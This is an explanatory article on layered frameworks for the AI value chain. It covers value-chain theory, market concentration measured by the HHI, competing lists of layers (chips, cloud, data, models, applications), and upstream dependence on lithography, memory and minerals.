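# Layered frameworks for analysing the AI value chain

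## What a layered framework is and the terms it uses

Some of the companies that bring artificial intelligence to users make chips, while others run data centres, train models or sell the finished product. A layered framework sorts this work into groups, so that an analyst can study each group as a market and then examine how the groups depend on one another. Companies, central banks, governments and academic researchers use such frameworks, mostly to find out who earns the money from AI and who could deny others access to it. Much of the vocabulary comes from business strategy in the 1980s and from research on international trade in goods such as clothing and electronics, and it fits AI imperfectly.

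### One question, traced back to the power supply

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which documents they need to renew a passport. The question goes first to the application, which provides the text box and manages the user's account. The application combines the question with the conversation history and standing instructions from the company that runs the service, then sends the combined text to a model.

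The model supplies the answer. In most chatbots it is a foundation model, a large model that its developer trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The model can do this because, months earlier, its developer adjusted billions of numerical parameters to fit data consisting of web pages, books, computer code and examples that people had written or graded. The application doesn't search those documents to answer the passport question unless it also runs a web search.

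All this computing happens in a data centre, which the model's developer often rents from a cloud provider. The cloud layer supplies machines, storage, network connections and the software that shares them among thousands of simultaneous users. Chips inside the machines supply compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run a model. Electricity powers the chips and their cooling equipment.

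Each of these six stops is a layer, meaning a group of activities that supply a similar input or product. Together, the layers form the AI stack, which people draw with physical inputs at the bottom and applications at the top. "Upstream" means nearer to the raw inputs and "downstream" means nearer to the final user. Moving downstream therefore means moving up the stack, which often confuses people. For example, a cloud provider is upstream of a model developer but below it in the stack.

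The layers are ordered by dependence, and only loosely by time. A model uses compute both in training and each time it answers a question, but it uses most of its data only in training. There is no single correct list of layers. *AI Ecosystem and Value Chain* (Billones, Lauresta et al., 2025) uses five: hardware, data management, foundational AI, advanced capabilities and delivery. Layers group activities rather than firms, so one firm can appear in several, which economists call vertical integration. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and offers a chatbot, so it appears in four of the six layers above.

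### Porter's value chain and value system

The phrase "value chain" originally described the activities of a single firm rather than a whole industry. Porter (1985), in *Competitive Advantage*, separated these activities to find the ones a firm does more cheaply or better than its rivals. The five primary activities are inbound logistics, operations, outbound logistics, marketing and sales, and service after the sale. The four support activities are procurement, technology development, human resource management and firm infrastructure, which includes planning, finance and legal work. For a model developer, collecting and cleaning data would count as inbound logistics and training as operations, though the fit is rough.

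"Value" here means the amount buyers are willing to pay for what the firm provides, which Porter measures by total revenue. Margin is that value minus the cost of performing all the activities.

Porter used the term "value system" for a firm's value chain together with those of its suppliers, distributors and buyers. *Value Creation and Value Capture in AI* (Lorente, 2025) uses cement as an example. A manufacturer turns stone into powder, a construction company buys the powder, and the result ends up in a property development. In Porter's terms, what people now call the AI value chain is a value system.

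The difference matters because Porter warned that a chain drawn for a whole industry is "too broad" to show where a firm's advantage comes from. His example is two airlines, People Express and United, which competed in the same industry but ran their boarding gates, crews and aircraft very differently. A layer labelled "models" has the same problem, because it groups a developer that charges for every use of a closed model with one that gives its model away. Layered frameworks can still be useful, since Porter was advising managers on how to beat rivals, and a regulator who wants to know whether a market has enough suppliers can work with less detail. But his warning is a good reason not to infer that a firm is profitable because its layer is.

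In Porter's scheme, a firm's product becomes an input to its buyer's own chain, and buyers of a general-purpose model come from almost every industry. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, therefore draws the AI chain as a vertical line that crosses the horizontal chains of other sectors. "Foundational AI firms" supply "implementors", which adapt a model for industries such as insurance or logistics. Those industries have suppliers and customers of their own, so the analyst has to choose where to end the chain.

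### Five relations between firms

Porter's value system maps who supplies whom, but it is less useful for working out who can give orders to whom. *The Governance of Global Value Chains* (2005), by Gary Gereffi, John Humphrey and Timothy Sturgeon, addresses this question for production spread across many firms and countries. It sorts the relations between buyers and suppliers into five kinds. Which kind appears depends on how complex the information they must exchange is, how far they can codify it (write it down as a specification), and how capable the suppliers are. The AI examples in the last column are illustrations and do not come from the 2005 theory.

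| Relation | Complexity | Ease of codifying | Supplier capability | An AI illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Low | High | High | A start-up rents a standard server by the hour and can switch to another provider tomorrow |
| Modular | High | High | High | An application sends requests to a model through a documented software interface |
| Relational | High | Low | High | A chip designer and a chip factory work out a new manufacturing process together |
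| Captive | High | High | Low | A small data-labelling contractor follows the detailed instructions of its only client |
| Hierarchy | High | Low | Low | A cloud company designs AI chips in-house for its own data centres |

The relations get tighter from the top of the table to the bottom, and the stronger party gains more control over the weaker one. In a hierarchy, at the bottom, both parties belong to the same firm.

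Foster notes that most work on digital industries has settled on the modular relation. Software interfaces let firms pass complicated requirements to each other with little discussion. The firms that write the standards or control a chokepoint hold the power in such a chain. A chokepoint is an input with few suppliers and no ready substitute, whose loss would stop production downstream.

Foster nonetheless considers the five-part scheme unsuitable for openly released AI, because it assumes a transaction. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and a company that does so may pay nothing and never speak to the developer. The connection between them is a licence, the technical habits that come with the software, or data that flows back to the developer. A second mismatch seems at least as important. In the theory's classic cases the powerful firm is a buyer,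 such as a clothing brand dealing with small factories, whereas in Foster's diagram of AI it is the seller, with many small firms as its customers. A "captive" firm in AI is therefore quite likely to be an application developer that depends on one model, and the 2005 scheme has no row for such a firm.

### Supply chain and value chain

Writers on AI often use "supply chain" and "value chain" interchangeably, but the distinction is useful. A supply chain is the set of organisations and components through which inputs pass to become a product. A value chain is the sequence of activities that add value to that product. Foster makes a similar distinction between supply chain studies, which follow the movement of technical resources, and value chain studies, which examine how value and labour are divided among participants.

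A translation service, for example, may involve a developer that trains a general model, a company that builds a translation tool on it, and a cloud provider that sells the tool to businesses as part of a package. A supply chain map records these dependencies and shows what would stop working if the original model disappeared. Ecosystem Graphs, a 2023 dataset that Foster cites, records such links for the major foundation models. To be a value chain map, it would also need to record what each company charges, spends and keeps.

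The two maps can highlight different firms. A component may be irreplaceable but cheap, so it stands out on the first map and barely shows on the second. Conversely, a strong brand may earn a large margin on a service that several competitors could quickly supply. Many studies with "value chain" in the title are really supply chain studies, as Foster also notes, usually because dependencies are often public and margins tend not to be.

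### Creating value, capturing it and having control

Three further terms are central to arguments about AI and power. Value creation is the benefit that an activity adds for users or buyers. Value capture is the part of that benefit that a firm keeps as profit. Control is the ability to decide whether, and on what terms, others can build, sell or use AI.

The three can fall to different firms. Imagine a start-up that downloads Llama 3, a model that Meta released in April 2024, and adapts it to summarise contracts for law firms. Suppose the tool saves a law firm 100 dollars of staff time a month, and the start-up charges 30 dollars for it. The start-up pays 27 of those 30 dollars to a cloud provider, whose own costs are 15 dollars.

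- The start-up creates value, since its work turns a free download into 100 dollars of saved time. It keeps 3 dollars, before paying its own staff.
- The cloud provider captures the most profit of any supplier, at 12 dollars.
- Meta receives nothing, but it set the terms. According to Foster, the licence was free only for companies with fewer than 700 million users, and it barred them from training other language models on Llama's output.

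The law firm gains the most, with 70 dollars of benefit that it does not pay for. Porter's measure would leave this benefit out because it counts revenue, which is 30 dollars here.

Even in this simple case, crediting the start-up with creating the value is partly a convention. The 100 dollars would also disappear without the model or the cloud, so each supplier could claim the full amount as its own contribution. Meta's control is also fairly weak. Foster points out that such licences work mainly through enforcement after a breach, and Meta cannot remove the copy from the start-up's servers, whereas a developer that offers its model only through its own servers can cut a customer off the same day.

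In real deals, firms do not always pay each other in money. In Lorente's account of the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft was the exclusive supplier of computing power and received privileged access to OpenAI's technology in return. An analysis of prices alone would have missed a good part of what Microsoft received. Microsoft was upstream of OpenAI as its cloud provider and downstream of it as a user of its models.

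### Measuring concentration

Claims about control usually begin with a claim that a layer has too few suppliers. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To calculate it, take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market of four firms with 25 per cent each scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. A market with a single firm scores 100² = 10,000, the maximum. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market in which one firm has 60 per cent and forty others have 1 per cent each scores 3,640, well above the market with four equal firms, even though it has 41 firms.

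Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture than the HHI itself. The ten equal firms in the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000) score 1,000, which converts back to ten. The lopsided market with 41 companies converts to about 2.7 equal-sized firms.

Under their 2023 merger guidelines, American competition authorities classify a market with a score above 1,800 as "highly concentrated" and presume that a merger in such a market is likely to enhance market power if it raises the score by more than 100 (Department of Justice, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, 2024). A market of about 5.6 equally sized firms would score 1,800. A merger between firms with shares of a and b per cent adds 2ab to the score, so a merger of two firms with 20 per cent each would add 800, eight times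 the threshold.

The threshold for a highly concentrated market was 1,800 from 1982 to 2010, then 2,500 until the 2023 guidelines returned it to 1,800, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. A market of four equal firms therefore went from moderately to highly concentrated in 2023, even though the market had not changed. The Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines through staff memos dated 18 February 2025, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025). By January 2026 the Federal Trade Commission was using them to assess AI mergers, as Brown (2026) reported in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*.

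Every HHI score also depends on how the market is defined. A supplier of AI chips has a very high share of "chips for training large models" and a much lower share of "processors". Porter complained in 1985 that managers who chase market share fall into endless debates about how to define the industry, and that a leading share is an effect of competitive advantage, not its cause. Both points apply to AI, so a high score is a reason to examine a layer more closely, but it does not establish that any firm there can dictate terms.

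### Where the disagreements lie

People who apply these tools to AI hold roughly six views. The layer-by-layer view is that the stack is a series of separate markets, which analysts should examine in turn. Supporters of the upstream view think control lies with the suppliers of chips, the machines that make them and the minerals that go into them. Supporters of the downstream view think it lies with the firms that own the models, applications and customer relationships. Those who hold the integration view give most weight to firms that operate in several layers. The network view is that ties between particular firms matter more than the layer each firm belongs to. The critical view is that layered analysis leaves out labour, environmental damage and value that has no price. Four practical disputes depend on which view is right: who earns the money at each layer, whether a concentrated layer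 gives its suppliers control, whether lawmakers can assign legal duties by layer, and whether a country needs its own supply of every layer.

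## The layer-by-layer view: separate markets arranged in sequence

On this view, each layer has its own products, sellers and barriers to entry, so an analyst should study chips and models separately before drawing conclusions about AI as a whole.

The economic reasoning rests on the difference between substitutes and complements. Two products are substitutes if a buyer can use one in place of the other, and complements if the buyer needs both. A cloud company that finds Nvidia's chips too expensive might buy from its rival AMD, but it can't use a dataset or a chatbot instead. So products are mostly substitutes within a layer and mostly complements across layers. Competition authorities define markets in much the same way, by asking what buyers would switch to if the price went up.

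A cheaper rival chip takes sales away from Nvidia, whereas a cheaper model probably increases them, because people use the model more and every use needs chips. An analyst who treated both as "more competition in AI" would misjudge Nvidia's position in one of the two cases.

### Opposite conditions in neighbouring layers

The best evidence for this view is how much conditions differ between layers. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that the number of developers offering language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active text models from 22 to 453. Over the same period, the price of using such a model, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 per cent.

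They also track which developers lead. For each month they find the cheapest model at each level of performance, and they call the line through these models the "AI Economic Frontier". The number of developers with a model on that line rose from two to eight in three years. A model stays on the line for only a few months before a better or cheaper one replaces it.

Little of this applies further upstream. In 2023, Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train and run models. Three companies dominate the cloud market. High fixed costs and long development times keep newcomers out of both markets. An average over the whole stack would not accurately describe the market for chips, cloud services or models.

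The price figures are per token, the fragment of text in which developers measure usage. A company's bill can rise even as that price falls, because AI agents that carry out long tasks use far more tokens than a chatbot does. The OECD also still calls the model market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms hold most of it. Even so, leading model developers face a kind of pressure from rivals that Nvidia and the large cloud companies mostly don't.

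### Five markets and what keeps rivals out of each

Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025) apply this approach to the whole stack in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*. The piece summarises a longer paper published in March 2025 by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, where both are economists. They divide the chain into hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications, then ask who sells in each layer and what protects those sellers from competition. Several of the market shares below come from extracts of the longer paper on the economics blog Conversable Economist.

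In hardware, Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the GPU market and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct production costs) of over 70 per cent. Gambacorta and Shreeti attribute this to an early start and to software. Nvidia first made GPUs for video games, and their ability to do many calculations at once turned out to suit AI. It also bundles them with CUDA, a software platform that makes them easier to program. CUDA has become the industry standard and works only with Nvidia's chips. AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon and Microsoft make competing chips, as do Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei in China, but on this account they also have to persuade developers to change tools.

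The cloud layer had three large sellers: Amazon Web Services with 31 per cent of the world market, Microsoft Azure with 24 per cent and Google Cloud with 11 per cent. Data centres are expensive to build, which limits entry, but the economists put at least as much weight on how hard it is for customers to switch providers. Providers charge customers "egress fees" to move their data out, and some of their software works only on their own platforms. They also bundle cloud services with other products, which makes switching harder still.

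Training data is a less concentrated layer than either of these, but it is becoming more concentrated. Developers built their early models largely from public material. As they run short of it, companies that hold private data about their own users gain an advantage. A popular product also generates more data, which can improve the product and attract more users, though Gambacorta and Shreeti caution that extra data may bring diminishing returns in some uses. They give no market share for the layer, and a meaningful one would be hard to calculate because developers have taken so much of the data from the web without buying it.

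They call the foundation model layer "more contestable", meaning roughly that newcomers can enter and the threat of entry restrains existing firms. In early 2025 they counted more than 300 models from 14 firms. Entry is made harder, however, by the need to spend heavily on training before earning anything, and by users' tendency to stay with the model they know. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 69 per cent of global generative AI revenue in 2023. The two economists warned that this ranking could change quickly, and the later OECD figures suggest the warning was justified.

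The application layer has many products, but a single product may dominate each narrow market within it. They give the example of chatbots, where ChatGPT received 60 per cent of all visits in 2024 despite many similar services. They attribute this largely to ChatGPT having arrived first.

Gambacorta and Shreeti describe a "cloud-model-data loop" through which a large company's strength in one layer strengthens its position in others. But most of the remedies they propose work on one layer at a time. Public datasets would help small developers in the data layer, public investment in open models would lower the cost of entry above it, and lower switching costs would reduce the cloud companies' market power. The need for separate remedies is probably the strongest practical argument for the layer-by-layer view, since a rule against egress fees does nothing for a programmer who depends on CUDA.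 A regulator who saw only one large "AI market" couldn't tell which of these measures it needed.

The layer-by-layer view also helps with a disagreement about when policymakers should intervene. Conversable Economist infers from the BIS figures that a firm that dominated in early 2025 might not do so a year or two later, whatever governments did, so policymakers should to a substantial extent let events run their course. The OECD agrees that acting early can hamper innovation, but warns that by the time policymakers act late, the market may already be concentrated. The right timing can differ by layer. Waiting does little harm in a layer where firms lead for only a few months, but it could do much more in chips or cloud, where a new competitor needs years to build anything.

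### What the market shares measure

The layer-by-layer view depends on consistent market boundaries, but the published cloud figures use different ones. According to the longer BIS paper, the three large providers had nearly 74 per cent of the 2023 market for "infrastructure as a service", the rental of basic computing power and storage. The paper treats this segment as the most relevant one for AI. The shorter summary and the OECD brief both present the 74 per cent as a share of the global cloud market. The providers' shares of that whole market are 31, 24 and 11 per cent, which add up to 66 per cent.

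The difference is large enough to change a legal presumption. American authorities treat a market as highly concentrated above an HHI of 1,800. The three shares of the wider market contribute

31² + 24² + 11² = 1,658

and the other 34 per cent adds between almost nothing, if many tiny firms divide it, and about 360, if three firms nearly match Google. The total could therefore fall on either side of the line. In the narrower segment, three firms with 74 per cent between them score at least 1,825 even with equal shares, which is the split that gives the lowest score. The same companies are certainly over the line in one market and only possibly over it in the other.

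Newer figures use a third definition, enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure services. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three companies' combined share at 63 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, with individual shares of 29, 20 and 13 per cent. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, using the same firm's data, reported a combined share of 67 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Amazon had lost two points over the preceding year and Google had gained two. Synergy's figure for the combined share has risen from 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, so the gap between these numbers and the 74 per cent does not show that the cloud has become more competitive since then.

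Comparing one layer with another is harder still. The cloud shares measure spending, while GPT-4's 69 per cent measures revenue and ChatGPT's 60 per cent measures visits, which count free and paying users equally. GPT-4's figure probably covers two layers as well, because OpenAI earned money both from developers who built on the model and from ChatGPT subscribers. The contrast between chips and models is large enough to hold despite these problems, but little evidence supports finer rankings, such as whether cloud is more concentrated than chatbots.

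### The chain as a production process

Billones and colleagues instead use layers to examine what work takes place in each one and what slows it down. They group the work into supply, value creation and delivery, following a scheme in McKinsey's *Exploring opportunities in the generative AI value chain* (2023). Supply covers infrastructure, cloud and data. Value creation covers preparing the data, building models and keeping them running, and delivery covers applications and services. Data appears in both of the first two groups because finding it counts as supply and cleaning it as value creation.

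Each of their five layers takes in inputs, processes them and passes its output to the next. A tool that flags anomalies in hospital scans, which is not their example, would go through the layers like this:

1. Hardware turns power, materials and chip designs into computing capacity. Data centre and cloud operators belong here too. The main bottleneck is cost, together with dependence on a concentrated global supply of GPUs.
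2. In data management, people collect, clean and label the data that a model will learn from. Careful labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so developers have to trade quality against quantity.
3. In foundational AI, a developer trains a general model on broad data and tests it. The expense limits this work to a few organisations. The resulting models are difficult to explain, and they can absorb biases from their data.
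4. In the advanced capabilities layer, a second developer adapts the general model to read scans, using patient data. The adapted model inherits any bias in the original, and the sensitive data creates privacy risks. Managers may also lack the skills to direct the project.
5. Delivery is where the hospital connects the tool to its records and daily routines, or rents it as an online service. Here the obstacles are complicated systems and a lack of trust or training among the staff.

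The researchers conclude that the last of these matters most. They call it the "last-mile" problem, a gap between what the technology can do and what managers and workers are ready to absorb. They therefore recommend that governments spend as much on skills as on digital infrastructure. They expect the obstacles to differ by country and suggest that in rich countries, ethics and governance may be a bigger problem than infrastructure.

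The researchers relied entirely on existing documents. They gathered 250 academic papers, industry reports and government documents, removed 64 duplicates and rejected another 100, mostly because they lacked enough detail on the layers. Two researchers then read the remaining 86 and labelled passages with short codes. They sorted the resulting 156 codes into 29 sub-themes and then into six themes: inputs, processes, outputs, stakeholders, bottlenecks and created value. Finally, they listed the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in each layer.

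This method is a reasonable way to find out what people have written about AI supply, but it can't establish some of the claims the study is most likely to be cited for, such as that the chain has five layers. The researchers selected documents partly for their relevance to those five layers, so the documents could add detail about each layer but were unlikely to provide evidence for a different number. The six themes have a similar problem, because inputs, processes, outputs and bottlenecks were already part of the plan for the mapping.

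The method also cannot rank the bottlenecks. A code records that a writer mentioned a problem, not how much damage it does, and an obstacle that appears in forty documents may do less damage than one that appears in four. A list of strengths and weaknesses has no common unit for comparing a shortage of GPUs with a shortage of trained managers. The researchers call for studies that measure the economic impact of each bottleneck, include interviews with the people involved and follow the chain over time. Their main finding could still be right. The OECD also says that broad productivity gains require firms to reorganise and to invest in data and skills, which may take a long time. That supports the claim that skills hold back delivery, but not the ranking of skills ahead of chips.

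The tables for each layer cast some doubt on how separate the layers are. The inputs to hardware include pre-trained models and training data, both of which should come from later layers, and its outputs include predictions, decisions and generated text. Predictions are also an output of three later layers. ChatGPT, an application by most definitions, is listed as an output of foundational AI. Some of this overlap is expected given the sources, because a paper about AI chips will mention what the chips compute. But it means the categories do not separate products in the way the BIS layers are meant to.

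Billones and colleagues present the Philippine case as a test of the framework, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests. They used bibliographic coupling, which links two publications when they cite the same earlier works. Adding up these links by country, they found two groups of countries linked to the Philippines. One included Germany, Italy, Canada and Brazil, and the other consisted of countries in Asia and the Middle East. They infer that Philippine AI takes its theory from the first group and its practical applications from the second.

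The map is based on shared references, so it shows what researchers read and how their work is connected, but not where the Philippines gets its chips, which models its companies use or what they earn. A study of the country's value chain would need import records, company accounts and interviews. The links also have no direction, so they cannot show who influenced whom. The split between theory and application seems to be a guess about the two groups, since the technique does not sort papers by layer.

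### Five lists and the reasons behind them

If layers existed in the economy independently of the people describing them, different analysts should arrive at similar lists. Their lists partly overlap, since all of them include chips, models and applications, but the analysts disagree about what else belongs.

The McKinsey scheme has six links, in this order: hardware, the cloud, foundation models, model hubs and machine learning operations (MLOps), applications, and services. Businesses find and access models through model hubs, and use MLOps tools to adapt and run them. *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026), by Nvidia's founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a more physical list that starts with energy, followed by chips, infrastructure, models and applications. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) has the longest list, using 14 labels to classify the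 relationships in a large dataset of AI organisations.

| Item | Billones and colleagues | Gambacorta and Shreeti | McKinsey | Huang | Cen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Input to hardware | No layer | No layer | Energy | Part of infrastructure |
| Chips | Hardware | Hardware | Computer hardware | Chips | Hardware |
| Data centres and cloud | Part of hardware | Cloud infrastructure | Cloud platforms | Infrastructure | Infrastructure |
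| Data | Data management | Training data | Within models and applications | No layer | Data |
| Models | Foundational AI, advanced capabilities | Foundation models | Foundation models | Models | Models, research |
| Tools for adapting and running models | Spread over several layers | No layer | Model hubs and MLOps | No layer | Platforms, operations |
| Applications | Delivery | Applications | Applications | Applications | Applications |
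| Help with adoption | Part of delivery | No layer | Services | No layer | Adoption |
| Capital | No layer | No layer | No layer | No layer | Capital |
| Talent | Surrounding condition | No layer | No layer | No layer | Talent |
| Safety, security and governance | Surrounding condition, partly in delivery | No layer | No layer | No layer | Three separate labels |

Much of the variation comes from the frameworks' different purposes. The BIS economists wanted to know where competition was weak. They separated chips from cloud because different firms dominate the two, for different reasons. Billones and colleagues merged them, which makes sense for a country that imports both. Merging them would be a poor choice for a competition authority, because it puts Nvidia in the same layer as its customers.

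The McKinsey article is meant as a starting point for assessing investment opportunities. This probably explains why it has no data layer, since its readers are looking for businesses to back and data appears mainly as something that makes a business worth backing. Its example is Harvey, a legal application whose developers adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 with legal documents. The article concludes that applications offer the most significant opportunity, especially those adapted with specialised data. This was a forecast made in 2023 from interviews, market reports and McKinsey's own research, not a finding about who was earning money.

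McKinsey's sixth link is services, which it defines as work "around specialized knowledge on how to leverage generative AI". McKinsey is a consulting firm that sells such work itself, and it has an AI business called QuantumBlack. The link is real, since companies do buy this advice, but neither the BIS economists nor Huang saw a need to include it.

Huang's interest is easier to see. He argues that energy is the "binding constraint" on AI, that every successful application draws on all the layers beneath it, and that the world still has to build trillions of dollars' worth of infrastructure. Much of that money would go to Nvidia. He is also enthusiastic about free models, and says that demand for chips and energy increased when DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model openly. This is again the logic of complements, which is sound economics and also serves Nvidia's interest in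 selling chips.

Huang's commercial interest is a reason to check his argument, not to reject it. The OECD, which has no such interest, partly agrees with him on energy. It lists robust energy systems among the critical inputs and says that electricity generation and grid connections can become a source of market power. Leaving data out of the five layers is harder to defend. Huang describes AI as a process that turns energy into intelligence, which leaves no obvious place for the writers, coders and labellers whose work the models learn from, or for the disputes over who owns that work. A government that planned around his layers could build the power stations and data centres before realising that it had no plan for data in its own language.

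His layers also change from one account to the next. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*, the second layer was "chips and computing infrastructure" and the third was cloud data centres. In the March article, chips have their own layer, and land and construction belong to infrastructure. Later, at the company's GTC conference, according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), he began the list with "land, power, and shell", put infrastructure before chips and added platforms. The list then had six items, but he still called it a five-layer cake. These differences matter little in a speech, but they would affect any market share or spending figure attached to "infrastructure".

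Cen and colleagues' labels fill most of the gaps in the other lists, and capital is the most important addition. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to 4 billion dollars in Anthropic, and Gambacorta and Shreeti report that the investment was conditional on Anthropic using Amazon's cloud. A list without capital would include the cloud contract but omit the investment that secured it. Lists without talent or safety have a similar gap, because hiring away a research team or testing a model for dangerous behaviour can affect what a developer can release without any product passing between layers.

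The drawback of the longer list is that its labels have no fixed order and several no longer refer to a market. Suppose one organisation tests another's model. Under Cen and colleagues' rules, the test counts as operations if it measures quality, research if it aims at new knowledge, safety if it looks for harmful behaviour, security if it checks resistance to attack, and governance if it checks compliance with rules. The same people could run all five tests on one model in the same week, and a competition authority looking for substitutes and complements would probably see a single market for testing.

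## The upstream view: control lies with chips, machines and minerals

Studying each layer as a separate market leaves open whether some layers have power over the rest. Supporters of the upstream view think the physical layers do. An application needs a model, the model needs chips, and nobody can make the most advanced chips efficiently without machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. On this view, an irreplaceable supplier has power over everything that depends on its product, however many firms compete downstream.

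The case that control lies upstream rests on how long a replacement would take. A start-up that loses access to one model can often switch to another within days, whereas a second source of ASML's machines would take many years at best. Dependence alone doesn't prove the case, because it runs both ways. Chips are worth little without software, and ASML needs chipmakers to buy its machines.

### AI as a production function

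Akimitsu (2026), an economist at the State University of New York, supports this view in *Artificial Intelligence* with measurements of the whole stack. Akimitsu treats AI as the output of a production function, a rule that relates output to inputs. The inputs include the familiar layers of the stack, which Akimitsu traces further upstream. Manufacturers make chips from logic, memory and packaging, using design software, lithography machines and other tools. Generating electricity takes either fuel or equipment that contains refined minerals.

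Akimitsu describes this function in words and doesn't estimate it, so the framework can't predict how much AI the world would lose if memory supply fell by a tenth. The framework identifies which inputs to measure, and Akimitsu then calculates the HHI for as many of them as the data allow.

| Layer | Largest supplier | HHI | Shares held by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | One provider, 19% | about 1,150 | Firms |
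| Cloud infrastructure | Three firms, 63% together | 1,410 | Firms |
| Chip-design software | Three firms, 74% together | 2,030 | Firms |
| High-bandwidth memory | One of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 | Firms |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | Firms |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | Firms |
| Cobalt refining | China, 79% | 6,241 | Countries |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 | Countries |
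| Graphite processing | China, 93% | 8,649 | Countries |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 | Countries |

Each figure has one of four confidence tiers. "Measured" values come from a primary count or an official statistic, such as each country's gallium output. "Derived" values, such as the HHI for gallium, are calculated from measured ones. "Modeled" values are documented estimates, such as the shares of cobalt refining, which come from an industry body. "Proxy" values, the lowest tier, are substitutes with a known gap, such as cloud revenue used in place of installed computing capacity. Akimitsu also publishes the data and code, which is unusual in a field that relies on paywalled market research.

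### What the upstream inputs do

Engineers lay out a chip's circuits with design software. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines then print the finest circuits onto silicon, using very short-wavelength light. Factories with these machines make the logic, the part of a chip that calculates. Taiwan has 92 per cent of leading-edge production.

A fast processor is of limited use if it has to wait for data. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that high-bandwidth memory reduces the wait by stacking several memory chips close to the processor. The three major suppliers of this memory are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks in a single unit, and affects how fast data moves, how much power the unit uses and how hot it gets. A fault during packaging can waste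 several expensive chips.

Silicon is the raw material for most chips. Copper carries power, graphite and cobalt go into batteries, and rare earths go into the magnets of some wind turbines. Gallium is less central to AI than its position in the table suggests. According to the US Geological Survey's *Gallium Statistics and Information*, about 79 per cent of American gallium consumption is in wafers made of gallium compounds. Manufacturers use these for lasers, radio chips and power electronics, while the main AI processors use silicon. A data centre therefore needs gallium mostly for supporting equipment, such as some of its optical connections.

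### How steep the gradient is

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises towards the upstream end of the stack, while public attention focuses on the downstream end. The figures for firms support the first claim well. The HHI rises at every step from models to cloud, memory, packaging and lithography, by too much for small errors to matter. AI accelerators are an exception to this order, since a single firm sells about 86 per cent of them. That share alone adds 7,396 points to the HHI for accelerators, far more than the total for the memory inside them.

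Extending the gradient to minerals is harder to justify, because the unit changes from firms to countries. When Akimitsu calculates the model layer by country, it scores about 5,539 on data for part of 2026, because American and Chinese organisations develop almost all leading models. Rare-earth mining scores lower, at 5,054, and so does copper refining, at 2,584. The country figures therefore show several serious dependencies on China, but they don't continue a gradient that starts at 1,150. Akimitsu presents the change in unit as a strength, arguing that a state holds the power over minerals and that no competition authority can order a foreign state to share its refineries.

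The figure for models is probably too low as well. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, and its customers are presumably more willing than most to switch. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of its activity in July 2026. The data doesn't include people who use ChatGPT directly.

Akimitsu's treatment of cloud computing has a similar effect. The figure of 1,410 leaves out the squared shares of every firm beyond the top three and is based on a broad definition of the market. Akimitsu writes that the broad definition makes the gradient look gentler than it is, but a low figure at the downstream end makes it look steeper. On the BIS paper's narrower definition, cloud is above the American threshold of 1,800. That is still far below packaging, but it weakens the claim that the downstream layers are safely below the threshold.

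### Expensive inputs and missing inputs

A supplier with no rivals could raise its price or stop selling. Akimitsu shows that these threats differ enormously for an input that makes up little of a product's cost. The input's cost share is

θ = (p × x) / C

where p is its price, x the quantity that goes into each unit of the product, and C the total cost of that unit. A price rise of 1 per cent raises the product's cost by θ per cent.

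Suppose an accelerator costs 30,000 dollars to make and contains 30 dollars' worth of some mineral. If the mineral's price rises tenfold, the accelerator costs only 270 dollars more to make, an increase of 0.9 per cent. But if the mineral is unavailable, and the manufacturer has no stock or substitute, it can't make the accelerator. Akimitsu concludes that the danger from minerals in computing hardware is lost supply.

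Electricity is a partial exception. It is the largest single operating cost of running a model, so a higher price makes the model more expensive to run, but it is a small share of the total cost once hardware is included. Here too, Akimitsu thinks access matters more than price, because a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection.

The best direct evidence for the supply threat comes from a model of a Chinese export ban on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. USGS (2024) estimated that a total ban would reduce American GDP by 3.4 billion dollars, with more than 40 per cent of the loss in semiconductor manufacturing. Gallium prices could rise by more than 150 per cent, but most of the damage would come from the lost supply. For gallium alone, *Quantifying potential effects of China's gallium and germanium export restrictions*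 (2024) estimates a loss of 3.1 billion dollars, with a range from 1.7 to 8.2 billion.

*Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) puts American imports of gallium metal at about 15 million dollars in 2025, plus 120 million dollars for gallium arsenide wafers. The modelled loss is roughly 200 times the value of the metal imports and 23 times the value of metal and wafers combined. The low value also makes a threat to withhold gallium more credible, because the exporting country would give up little revenue.

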